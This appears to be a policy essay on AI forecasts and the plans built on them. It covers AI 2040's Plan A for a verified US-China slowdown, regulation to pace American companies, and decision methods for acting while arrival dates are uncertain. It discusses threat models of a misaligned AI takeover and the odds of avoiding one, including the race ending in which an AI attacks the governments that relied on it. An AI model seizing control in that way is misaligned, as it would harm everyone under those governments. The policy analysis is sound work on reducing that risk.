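Alexander estimates that developing the monitoring devices would take one to two years. If engineers started in January 2027, the devices would be ready between January 2028 and January 2029. That is a year or more before automated coding in the 2030 case, but too late if AI takes over research in 2027. A government on the shorter schedule would have to begin with a complete stop, because inspectors can verify that nobody is training a large model more easily than that someone is training one safely. *A short summary of AI 2040* reports that the authors expect slow progress on verification to make Plan A riskier, more frantic and more expensive, but that they would still recommend it.

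A deal can also last too long. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, while the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He assumes that China hides 1.5% of its chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

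Extra years before the deal give engineers more time to build verification tools, but better technology also reduces the number of chips needed to train a dangerous AI, which makes the training easier to hide. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips in 2030, and that the number falls to a third each year (an invented rate). By 2035 it takes about 400, which someone could hide in an ordinary building.

#### The alternatives

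*AI 2040* also sketches what happens if the United States chooses differently. The table gives Lifland's medians, as Hamamoto reports them, for attempts that start in early 2029. It also gives the range of five authors' views on how likely each plan is to happen. In this table, takeoff ends when AI becomes capable of taking over, which may be before superintelligence.

| Plan | What the United States does | Takeoff length | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance that it happens |
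|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees on a verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and spends the larger lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Going from Plan D to Plan C adds only about five weeks to the takeoff but raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points. Going from C to B adds one or two years and raises it by only 10. On these estimates, a few weeks of serious safety work at the critical moment reduce the risk of takeover more than a year or two gained by sabotage. Lifland says he is very unsure of the exact figures, and they come from people who already favour Plan A. Still, it seems right that the value of extra time depends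 on when and how it is used.

Plan A's advantage comes largely from delaying *after* AI becomes useful for alignment research. In Lifland's comparison, Plan A gets a million researcher-years of safety work and Plan D gets 200. If AI simply arrived ten years later and 1,000 people (an invented number) worked on safety in the meantime, they would contribute 10,000 researcher-years, or 1% of Plan A's total.

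A sixth option, Plan S, stops frontier development altogether. The authors are sympathetic to it and think it might be better than Plan A, but they recommend A because they expect a full stop to collapse within a decade or so, with less safety research done by then. Others would accept that risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, allows for a halt lasting decades and sets out stages for reaching it. The choice between the two plans depends on how durable a treaty would be and how much researchers could learn from more capable AI, and hardly at all on the arrival date.

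#### What if progress is faster or slower?

*AI 2040* expects AI companies to succeed in building smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years, and its authors want a deal soon because they don't know how much time is left. Alexander adds that the deal's schedule is provisional, and that they will recommend going slower or faster than in the story if conditions in the 2030s warrant it.

They say much less about a world in which AI stalls by itself. *A short summary of AI 2040*, which is generally admiring, describes this as a shortcoming, and a commenter on Astral Codex Ten wanted more on what to do if self-improvement slows down. The omission matters because much of the plan's appeal depends on what would happen without it. An agreement that allows for a decade of enormous economic growth looks like a small sacrifice if the default is a one-year takeoff in 2030. But if takeoff would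 otherwise be gradual and come in the 2040s, the same inspections and research rules are a heavy burden, because people would have had the extra time anyway.

### Pacing American companies first

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 5 August 2026) says it may be better to regulate American companies first and then widen the rules into an international agreement. In *AI 2040* the agreement comes first, so the order of the plan had begun to change before the authors' forecasts moved back to 2027. The paper argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

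They offered several tentative proposals, which Hamamoto summarises:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier AI, including models that companies use only internally
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (say 70%) and for safety research that others can inspect (say 25%)
- a limit on the AI that companies may use to automate research, for example only models that finished training at least nine months ago
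- a maximum level of risk, judged by outside assessors

The nine-month rule has more effect the faster AI improves, which is useful when nobody knows the date. Suppose the newest model gives a coding uplift of 4. If the part above 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimated in August, a model nine months older gives an uplift of only 1.9. If it doubles every 15 months, the older model gives 3.0 and the company loses much less.

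The minimum shares are more drastic, since together they would leave only 5% of computing power for everything else. In September, Kokotajlo suggested a milder limit to a Senate subcommittee. He cited estimates that the leading companies spend about half their computing power on AI research, and proposed cutting that to around 10%. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output, as in Ho and Whitfill's middle case, this fivefold cut would reduce output to about a third of its previous level. A year's worth of algorithmic progress would then take nearly three years.

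### The November call for a pause

By November, METR's evidence from Anthropic had persuaded Lifland and colleagues that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. That month, they called it "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier development or slow it substantially. Ideally, they said, the whole industry would pause and an international agreement would follow, which they linked to *AI 2040*.

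The final goal is therefore the same as in July. The order of steps is different, but the August proposals had already put domestic measures first, for reasons that didn't depend on a date in 2027. The changes in November were greater urgency and a preference for a pause, the bluntest of the August proposals. A pause is simpler to set up than the others, which matters a lot if there are only months to do it.

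A pause that covers only American companies gives negotiators only until China catches up. If China is six months behind and keeps its usual pace, that takes six months. If half its progress depends on American models and ideas (an invented share), catching up takes a year. Plan A's first round of declarations and inspections takes most of a year even with both governments cooperating, so for the American lead to last that long, China would have to join early or slow down a great deal.

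The case for pausing *now* depends on when AI would otherwise automate research. Suppose an agreement can hold for ten years before politics or technology undermines it. If it starts in 2027 and automation would have come that year, all ten years reduce the danger. If automation would have come in 2035, only the last two do. Preparations such as building verification devices and counting chips don't have this drawback, because a government can leave them unused until it needs them.

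### Would the United States and China ever agree?

Many critics doubt the deal regardless of the timeline. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the scenario had skipped the hard political step, in which an American president comes to see AI and China as a single issue when most politicians treat them as two. The reader also asked why a frightened government would negotiate over private companies when it could take them over.

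*Plan A by AI 2040* expects the worst arguments to be over quotas. The scenario limits each country's production of chips and robots, and no obvious formula suits both the United States and China. Per-person limits would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on what each country already has. These problems would be the same in 2027 and 2035.

*AI 2040* replies that China would have reasons to accept, because it also fears losing control of AI and, being behind, would improve its position through an enforced tie. This is a fair answer for the late 2020s, but it depends on the American lead. If China draws level by the mid-2030s, a tie would no longer improve its position. The United States might then be keener on a tie, but the negotiation would differ from the one in *AI 2040*.

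Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow disasters, as nuclear safety rules followed Chernobyl. A crisis caused by AI might briefly make cooperation possible. More years give such a crisis more time to happen, provided that AI is capable enough to cause one and weak enough for governments to recover. A long takeoff would allow time for that, but in *AI 2040*'s default trajectory, AI goes from matching top experts to superintelligence in two months, so a crisis caused by expert-level AI would be nearly useless as a warning.

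Alexander similarly wants Plan A to be already written down when a crisis makes politicians look for ideas. Its authors don't think it is likely either, and give it odds of 3–15%. But by Lifland's estimates, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by almost five points. So the low odds are not much of a reason to stop pursuing Plan A, though they are a reason to prepare a fallback, as Alexander wants. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, adds that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth, so the rivals may have hidden problems of their own.

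One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement accepted the idea of a deal but objected to publishing all research, arguing that this would speed up the search for an algorithm that makes a dangerous AI possible on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict what researchers tell each other. Kokotajlo was open to this if the political will existed, but he worried that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an AI is safe.

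Another commenter preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Plan A instead keeps building data centres. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, Larsen thinks building them is wise only if secret projects are a serious danger and both the verification and the threat to destroy the chips are reliable. If the deal failed with the data centres intact, the race would resume with far more computing power than before.

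### Defence and resilience

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks AI 2027 underestimates everyone except the AI that takes over. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that a world with technology advanced enough to wipe out humanity would also have much better defences. Buildings could filter and disinfect their air, software could have far fewer exploitable bugs, and people's own AI could warn them about manipulation. He says this argument gets more convincing as timelines get longer.

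That seems right for physical defences. Installing air filters in millions of buildings takes years whatever AI can design, so a country that starts in 2027 might finish before a takeoff in the mid-2030s but not before one in 2027. But defences may not help if the attacker controls them. In AI 2027's race ending, governments have handed their militaries and economies to the AI that later attacks them. *AI 2040* recommends substantial defences against biological weapons too, but strongly prefers prevention because it expects the attacker to have a large advantage.

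Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware as a way to delay it. His argument weakens the case for slowing down less than the case for helping one careful company win, because strong defences would make it less important who comes first.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with more of the AI 2027 scenario. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations had to adapt to them. They want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm from AI and recover, through measures such as better cyber defences, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They distrust attempts to confine powerful AI to a few licensed organisations because they consider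 such restrictions hard to enforce and likely to concentrate power.

Resilience depends on learning from moderate failures, so it suits a takeoff that lasts several years. It is less reassuring if takeoff happens inside a few AI companies within a year. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals and banks, would not delay that kind of takeoff, because a company can use AI to speed up its own research, as Anthropic did in 2026.

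The two camps are closer on what to do before anyone knows who is right. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) reports that members of both agreed that alignment is unsolved, that transparency and auditing are worth having, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also agreed that very capable AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Their remaining dispute is largely about whether that will happen soon, so this is one of the few policy disagreements that a change in timeline forecasts could settle.

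### How ready are governments at the end of 2026?

The main American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. It is voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Auditors could supply some of the evidence that the committee in AI 2027 lacked, but nothing in those commitments would make a company stop.

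Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is close to what Lifland and colleagues want. But most of that bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it were enacted in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028. That would be well before automated coding if it arrived in 2030, but too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027.

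Lawmakers also have to define what they are restricting. Lorica (2026), who is sceptical of new AI rules, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether a pause on self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training program, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. He isn't sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition. The nine-month rule avoids some of this difficulty because a regulator could check a model's age, but the rule would still have to define what counts as research.

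AI companies have themselves asked for rules, but they want different ones. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of five leading developers and found a variety of proposals without clear rules. Anthropic has gone furthest towards slowing down. In June it became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

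Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that a 14-day version is already running inside Anthropic. Two weeks is short enough for a company to accept even if its nearest rival is only three weeks behind, but it is a small fraction of the time set aside for safety in any of the authors' plans.

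In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. The statement says plainly that those tools don't exist yet. It doesn't ask for a pause, so people who disagree about AI timelines could sign it.

China has reasons to be suspicious of such appeals. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before its June call for a pause. Opening negotiations requires some trust in the other side's motives, even if the resulting deal is meant to rely on verification instead.

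Diplomacy is moving much more slowly than the forecasts expect AI to. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the United Nations' first global dialogue on AI governance, which brought all 193 member states to Geneva for two days in July 2026. The next session is in New York in May 2027. The AI 2027 authors' November extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028, so AI might already have taken over AI research by that session, or might do so before the following one.

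## Choosing a policy while the date is uncertain

A government has to choose its policies before forecasters agree on a date, but it can still work out how likely each measure is to be ready in time. To do this, it needs the measure's completion date and a forecaster's whole probability distribution over dates, not just the median.

### Will a measure be ready in time?

Suppose an AI company is considering two ways to protect its model weights. It could restrict access and keep the weights in fewer places by June 2027, or replace its insecure hardware by January 2030. Both dates are invented. Suppose also that each measure helps only if it is in place before the Automated Coder arrives.

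Both dates happen to be among the percentiles that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. On his forecast, there is a 90% chance that the access limits will be in place before the Automated Coder arrives, and a 50% chance that the new hardware will be.

Kokotajlo's 10th percentile for the arrival of the Automated Coder was January 2027, and his median was November 2027. Linear interpolation between them gives a 30% chance that it arrives by June 2027, so the access limits have a 70% chance of being in time. His 90th percentile was April 2030, so the new hardware, due in January 2030, has little more than a 10% chance of being in time, or about 12% if the tail of his distribution declines exponentially. Halstead put the chance of arrival by January 2030 at 60%, which gives the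 hardware a 40% chance. Linear interpolation between his percentiles gives the access limits an 82% chance.

| Forecast from August 2026 | Ready in June 2027 | Ready in January 2030 | Value the slow measure needs, relative to the fast one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 90% in time | 50% in time | 1.8 times |
| Halstead | 82% | 40% | 2.1 times |
| Kokotajlo | 70% | 12% | About 6 times |

The last column divides one probability by the other. If the company can afford only one measure, then under all three forecasts it should choose the access limits when new hardware is worth less than 1.8 times as much as they are, and the hardware when it is worth more than six times as much. The choice depends on the forecast only between those two values. If new hardware is worth three times as much, for example, the company should buy it under Lifland's or Halstead's forecast but not under Kokotajlo's.

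Someone who trusts the three forecasts equally should average the probabilities before dividing. The averages are 81% and 34%, so the required value is 2.4 times. Averaging the last column instead produces a figure above 3 and gives Kokotajlo's forecast too much weight.

The same percentiles imply that, on Kokotajlo's forecast, each month of delay between January and November 2027 lowers the chance of being in time by about four percentage points. On Lifland's forecast, each month of delay between June 2027 and January 2030 lowers it by only about 1.3 points.

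A government that looked only at Lifland's median and aimed to finish everything by the end of 2029 would accept a 50% chance of being late, probably without noticing. Planning only for the median also makes it easy to overlook cheap measures that would be ready in time if the date turned out to be early.

Treating a late measure as worthless is a simplification. New hardware that arrives a year after automated coding still protects later models if takeoff is slow. The deadline for such a measure should be a later milestone, such as TED-AI.

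The November forecasts leave less time, though their headline figures allow only a rougher calculation. Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. If "likely" means more than 50%, a measure that must be in place before that arrival but is ready in January 2028 will probably be late. If it only has to come before TED-AI, it has a 35–65% chance of being in time, depending on the forecaster. A measure ready in June 2027 would probably be late if the median is February 2027, as in the simulations that match METR's estimate, but probably in time if the median is July or September, as in the extrapolation of research taste. All these dates assume that nobody slows AI down, so a pause would give every other measure more time.

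### Should early or late arrival count for more?

So far, we have assumed that protecting the weights is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of each timeline from its leverage, which is the impact a given strategy would have if that timeline turned out to be correct. Someone deciding where to spend money or effort should consider both.

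People who give early arrival extra weight usually argue that hardly anyone is prepared for it, so each additional person makes more difference. They also argue that early arrival leaves no later chance to act. If AI automates coding in 2037 rather than 2027, other people will have had ten more years to work on the same problems.

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, Forethought's note as posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the usual arguments for prioritising short timelines are important but argues that they omit major considerations in favour of longer ones. One consideration it describes as neglected is the expected value of the future under each timeline. Preventing an AI takeover achieves more if people would then use the future well, and how well they would use it may depend on how long they had to prepare. A longer timeline also gives organisations time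 to train people and learn which kinds of work help.

The readiness sum shows how much this dispute can matter. Suppose that protecting the weights does three times as much good if the Automated Coder arrives before January 2030 as it does if it arrives later. On Lifland's forecast, there is a 40% chance that it arrives early but after the access limits are ready, and a 50% chance that it arrives late and the limits are ready. The value of the limits is therefore 3 × 0.4 + 0.5, or 1.7. The new hardware is ready in time only in the late cases, so its value is 0.5. It would have to be more than 3.4 times as good to be the better choice. The last column below assumes instead that protection does twice as much good if the Automated Coder arrives late.

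| Forecast | Equal leverage | Early arrival counts triple | Late arrival counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Halstead | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Kokotajlo | 6 | 16 | 3.4 |

The figure of 3.4 appears twice, so someone who accepts Lifland's dates and cares most about early arrival should make the same choice as someone who accepts Kokotajlo's dates and cares most about late arrival, although the two forecasters' medians are more than two years apart. Advisers who recommend different policies may still agree about the dates.

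#### Testing the case for early arrival

The argument from neglect assumes that the neglected work could succeed in the time left. A research programme that needs five years would finish too late if superintelligence arrives in one, however neglected the work is. Mowshowitz hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. If none exists, the extra weight on early arrival should go mainly to measures that gain time.

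A better argument is that work for early arrival usually stays useful. A commenter on *broad timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones and do little harm there, with less transfer in the other direction. This is clearly true of access limits, which would still protect the weights in 2035. It is less true of a pause, because one that starts in 2027 may have collapsed by the time it would do the most good. The commenter also sees a reasonable case for prioritizing longer timelines if much of the work should go into making the future better, as opposed to preventing disaster, because that work may have more leverage on longer timelines. The commenter doesn't currently accept this case, but is very unsure.

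#### Testing the fear of a false alarm

The other objection is that people who warn about 2027 and turn out to be wrong will find it harder to get people to listen in 2032. Press coverage in January 2026 suggests that this risk is real, since newspapers reported AI 2027's revised dates as a retreat even though its authors had never been confident of 2027.

Forecasters can reduce the harm from a missed prediction but not remove it. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt writes that an event someone honestly gives a 50% chance will often not happen, so a single miss shouldn't change anyone's mind much. But he thinks it is very important that people who made the prediction admit the miss and update their views.

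The harm from a forecast that proves too early also depends on what people do with it. A company that tightened access to its model weights in 2027 wouldn't look foolish in 2030, but a campaign that called 2027 the last year to act might. This is a reason to be careful with public deadlines, and a much weaker reason to put off the work.

Recent forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and their predictions for the next six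 months would have worked well as predictions for the next six to 18 months. An adviser who told a government to relax in 2025 has therefore lost credibility too, although these results cover only one short period, and a forecaster who was right about general progress could still be wrong about the automation of research.

#### Doing the fast work first

Someone who can't settle the question of leverage could spend the next year on fast measures and return to slow ones if AI hasn't automated coding by then. On Halstead's forecast, putting off the new hardware until January 2031 lowers its chance of being in time from 40% to about 36%, a small loss. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the delay roughly halves a chance of only 12%. It would do more harm to a ten-year programme that could barely finish in time anyway.

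This order can meet two conditions that Mowshowitz sets. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it expects everything to happen in 2027 and has no fallback if it doesn't. The fallback exists only if someone restarts the slow measures, so the plan has to include restarting them.

### Assumption-based planning

Assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army, is one method for dealing with forecasts that may be wrong. Planners start with an existing plan, list what has to be true for it to work, and pick out the assumptions that might fail and would ruin the plan if they did. For each of these, they choose a *signpost* (an event that would show the assumption failing), a *shaping action* to make failure less likely, and a *hedging action* to limit the damage.

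The plan to replace hardware by January 2030 assumes that nobody will train an AI able to automate research before then. On Lifland's August forecast, the Automated Coder alone has a 50% chance of arriving by that date. A rise in coding uplift would be a signpost that the assumption may fail. The company could shape events by ordering the hardware early and hedge by introducing the access limits now.

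Listing assumptions can also reveal problems unrelated to dates. RAND's security levels, which AI 2027 uses, describe human attackers. In the scenario, OpenBrain has reached the third level by mid-2026. In August, the AI Futures Project found it unclear how to fit AI agents into the scale. It didn't think Anthropic and OpenAI deserved the third level, because they weren't yet secure against such agents, although security might be better for model weights alone. A company that limited its staff's access to the weights but let AI agents run freely on the same computers would have the wrong plan whether the forecast date was 2027 or 2035.

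### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which also comes from RAND, is useful when people can't agree on probabilities. Analysts test several candidate plans in many possible futures, usually with a computer model. They look for the futures in which each plan does badly, and for a plan that never does very badly. A common measure is regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future.

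Suppose a government has a fixed budget for verifying an AI agreement with China. It could pay for inspectors who count chips and check that nobody is training large models, for monitoring devices that would allow safe research to continue, or for some of each. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100. The inspectors do worse over time because training a dangerous AI takes fewer chips each year.

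| Plan | Automated coding by the end of 2027 | Around 2030 | Mid-2030s | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Devices only | 0 | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| Some of each | 40 | 65 | 60 | 15 |

The mixed plan isn't the best in any column, but it is never more than 15 points behind.

The best choice depends on how likely someone thinks automated coding is by the end of 2027. If the two later futures are equally likely, buying only devices gives the highest expected score when that chance is below about 24%. Inspectors alone are best when it is above about 73%, and the mixed plan is best in between. Interpolating from the August forecasts gives a chance of about 19% for Lifland, 30% for Halstead and a little over 50% for Kokotajlo. So Lifland would choose only devices, and the other two would choose the mixed plan. Lifland's forecast is close enough to the boundary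 that he might choose the mixed plan anyway, since it would lower his expected score only slightly.

A plan can also seem robust because it is vague. "Strengthen international cooperation on AI" sounds sensible whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2037, but nobody could score it in the table. A useful test is to name a future in which the measure would fail. Inspectors, for example, would fail if a dangerous training run needed only a few hundred chips.

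Greenblatt did something similar with a vague forecast. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 and compared it to a country of geniuses in a data centre. Greenblatt interpreted this as AI that could automate AI research, remote scientific work at most companies and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He proposed calling the prediction false if AI obviously couldn't do *any* of these by the start of July 2027. A government could make its own measures specific in the same way, replacing "verify the agreement" with a number of inspectors, a data centre size and a date.

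### Adaptive plans and triggers

In an adaptive plan, a government takes some steps now and decides in advance what would trigger others. Each trigger needs a measurement, a threshold, someone responsible for checking whether it has been reached, and an action to take if it has. Agreeing on these early makes it harder for officials to explain the evidence away when acting becomes inconvenient.

The threshold has to leave enough time for the action. Coding uplift gives a simple example. Let *L* be the time the government needs, *d* the time in which the part of uplift above 1 doubles, and *U* the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. The government should act when uplift reaches

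1 + (*U* − 1) ÷ 2^(*L*/*d*).

Suppose the inspections take nine months to set up, and measuring uplift and agreeing on the result takes another three. Kokotajlo's August estimates are an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder and a doubling time of five months, which mean the government should start when uplift reaches 4.6. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, it should start at 2.8. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April 2026, so a government that believed them and expected the faster growth should already have started, but one that used Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 for August would still have been waiting.

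Greater certainty among forecasters is a poor trigger for policy. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow its forecast, the AI Futures Project answered that uncertainty should shrink on average but could easily grow. The forecasters will probably become slightly more confident if AI seems to be arriving on schedule or sooner, but they may become less confident if it seems to be arriving later, because the remaining probability spreads over more years. A government that demands a confident forecast before acting is therefore more likely to get one when little time is left.

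Some policy triggers should not depend on arrival dates. In AI 2027, China starts combining its AI companies in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project judged in August that this hadn't happened, since it would probably have heard by then. Whether China has started combining its companies is a better guide for a government deciding whether to race than any forecast of automated coding.

### Kokotajlo's list, a year later

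When the AI Futures Project published its new model on 30 December 2025, Kokotajlo listed the evidence he would look for and how it would probably change his forecasts. His list is therefore a good source of triggers, and most of it can now be checked.

| Evidence | Expected effect on his dates | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trends, especially time horizons | Earlier if they kept up their pace or accelerated | Met by April |
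| Coding uplift | He would refit the model, and perhaps rebuild it, once he had a reliable trend | Partly met: the model used uplift from August, but the data were weak |
| AI revenue in 2026 | Earlier if it grew fourfold or more, later if twofold or less | Met at Anthropic |
| How much AI's performance improves with more time on a task, compared with people's | Could be large in either direction | Not among the reasons he gave for his August forecast |
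| Takeoff | He expected little evidence within a year | METR's November report provided some |

The revenue test is the best designed because it has an upper and a lower threshold, and he would do nothing if revenue fell between them. It is still slightly ambiguous, since "AI revenue" could mean one company's revenue or the whole industry's. A government would need to specify which before the figures came in.

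He had doubts about the time horizon test from the start. Longer tasks cost more to build, and METR has to pay skilled people to complete them. He worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, which might make it impossible to tell steady growth from growth heading towards infinity. METR was already unable to reliably measure the jump at the start of 2026.

The choice of tasks can also change when AI meets a horizon trigger. Redwood Research estimated that AI's 50% horizon was about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, and a half to a third as long on typical work inside AI companies as on METR's. If horizons double every 3.5 months, AI would reach a given horizon about 15 months earlier on the easily checked tasks than on METR's, and about four or five months later on the internal work. If a government's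 plan used "a horizon of one month" as a trigger without naming the tasks, officials could disagree for a year and a half about whether AI had reached it.

Kokotajlo had hoped for a high-quality study of coding uplift every six months, but he got mainly company surveys and a METR trial that many developers refused to join. The AI Futures Project still gave uplift the most weight in its August model, partly because the uplift an Automated Coder would provide is clearer than the time horizon it would need.

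His list also omitted the evidence that changed his view most, an outside evaluator's estimate of how fast one company was improving its AI. He had warned that the list was far from complete. An adaptive plan therefore needs regular reviews as well as triggers, to consider evidence nobody thought to list.

That evidence should trigger some parts of a plan before others. After METR's report, Davidson changed his arrival date a lot but his view of an intelligence explosion only moderately, while Tadepalli thinks the report gives no reason to expect an AI researcher to become superhuman in other fields. On either view, the evidence is a good trigger for securing weights and research secrets, but a weaker one for measures that matter only once AI can do almost every job.

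### Triggers that outsiders can't observe

Kokotajlo had another reason for expecting to change his forecast. In December he wrote that he had private information pointing towards somewhat earlier dates, and that he planned to revisit the forecast in one to three months. In April he did move his median earlier, but readers couldn't tell how much the private information had contributed. This is harmless in a blog post, but if a government's plan relied on private information in the same way, outsiders couldn't check whether the government had kept its promise.

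Many triggers tied directly to automated research have this problem. Greenblatt expected that employees of AI companies could judge fairly easily whether AI had automated research there, but that outsiders might have to wait if the companies didn't release their best models. He also derived intermediate milestones for Anthropic's forecast by compressing AI 2027's timeline to 60% of its length. On that schedule, AI would make research engineers about five times faster by September 2026. Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about 12 times in October, which suggests AI was ahead of schedule, while Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 times for August suggests it was well behind. A government using this milestone would first have to decide whose figure to use.

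Some things outsiders can observe aren't very informative. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025. Greenblatt thought this hadn't happened, but he considered the share of code written by AI a poor measure. Claude was probably writing most of the code Anthropic's engineers committed, yet employees put their speedup at only 20–40%.

METR's report on Anthropic shows which parts of a trigger can be public. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng whose title means "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", reports that the faster rise in benchmark scores is public, but the estimates of algorithmic progress and the figures on Anthropic's main research inputs are not. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information might help other developers speed up their own research.

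Ifeng suggests watching whether AI's help with research makes the next model arrive sooner, and then whether that model shortens the wait for the one after it. Anyone can follow release dates, and two shorter intervals in a row would be better evidence than one. But a company can also shorten the interval between releases by holding a finished model for less time, so the government would do better to require companies to report when each model finishes training.

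If the evidence has to stay secret, an outside evaluator could report only whether a company has crossed the threshold. METR's agreement with Anthropic came close to this, because METR could publish its main conclusions even where Anthropic removed the supporting data. The government would have to decide beforehand how sure the evaluator needs to be. METR wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were 1.3 or 3, so if the threshold were 1.5, METR might have been unable to say whether Anthropic had crossed it.

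## Revising a published scenario that readers have anchored on

A government that updates its plan also has to persuade people who still have an older forecast in mind, which is harder than publishing a new date. By late 2026, a reader could have picked up 2027 from the title of AI 2027, 2034 from newspapers in January 2026, or 2027 again from the authors' November update.

### Why a correction may not undo a story

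Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted to reach a wide audience, and that the subject "feels more pressing or real" in a scenario than in an abstract argument. People are also more likely to read a story to the end. But experiments on judgment suggest that the same qualities can make it hard for readers to let go of a story's date.

Anchoring is people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* describes the best-known experiment, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of numbers stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

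*Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* compared people's estimates before and after they saw an anchor. On average, the estimates shifted by 21% of their original value, or by 18% when the anchor was too low. If someone who expected superintelligence in ten years had read AI 2027 in April 2025 and shifted by 18%, their estimate would have moved nearly two years closer, to mid-2033. The comparison is loose, because a forecast comes with arguments that can be good reasons to change an estimate. Still, two years is about as large as several of the AI 2027 authors' own revisions.

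Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment in which 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. Similarly, someone who has read only AI 2027 has imagined an intelligence explosion in 2027, month by month, but not one in 2035.

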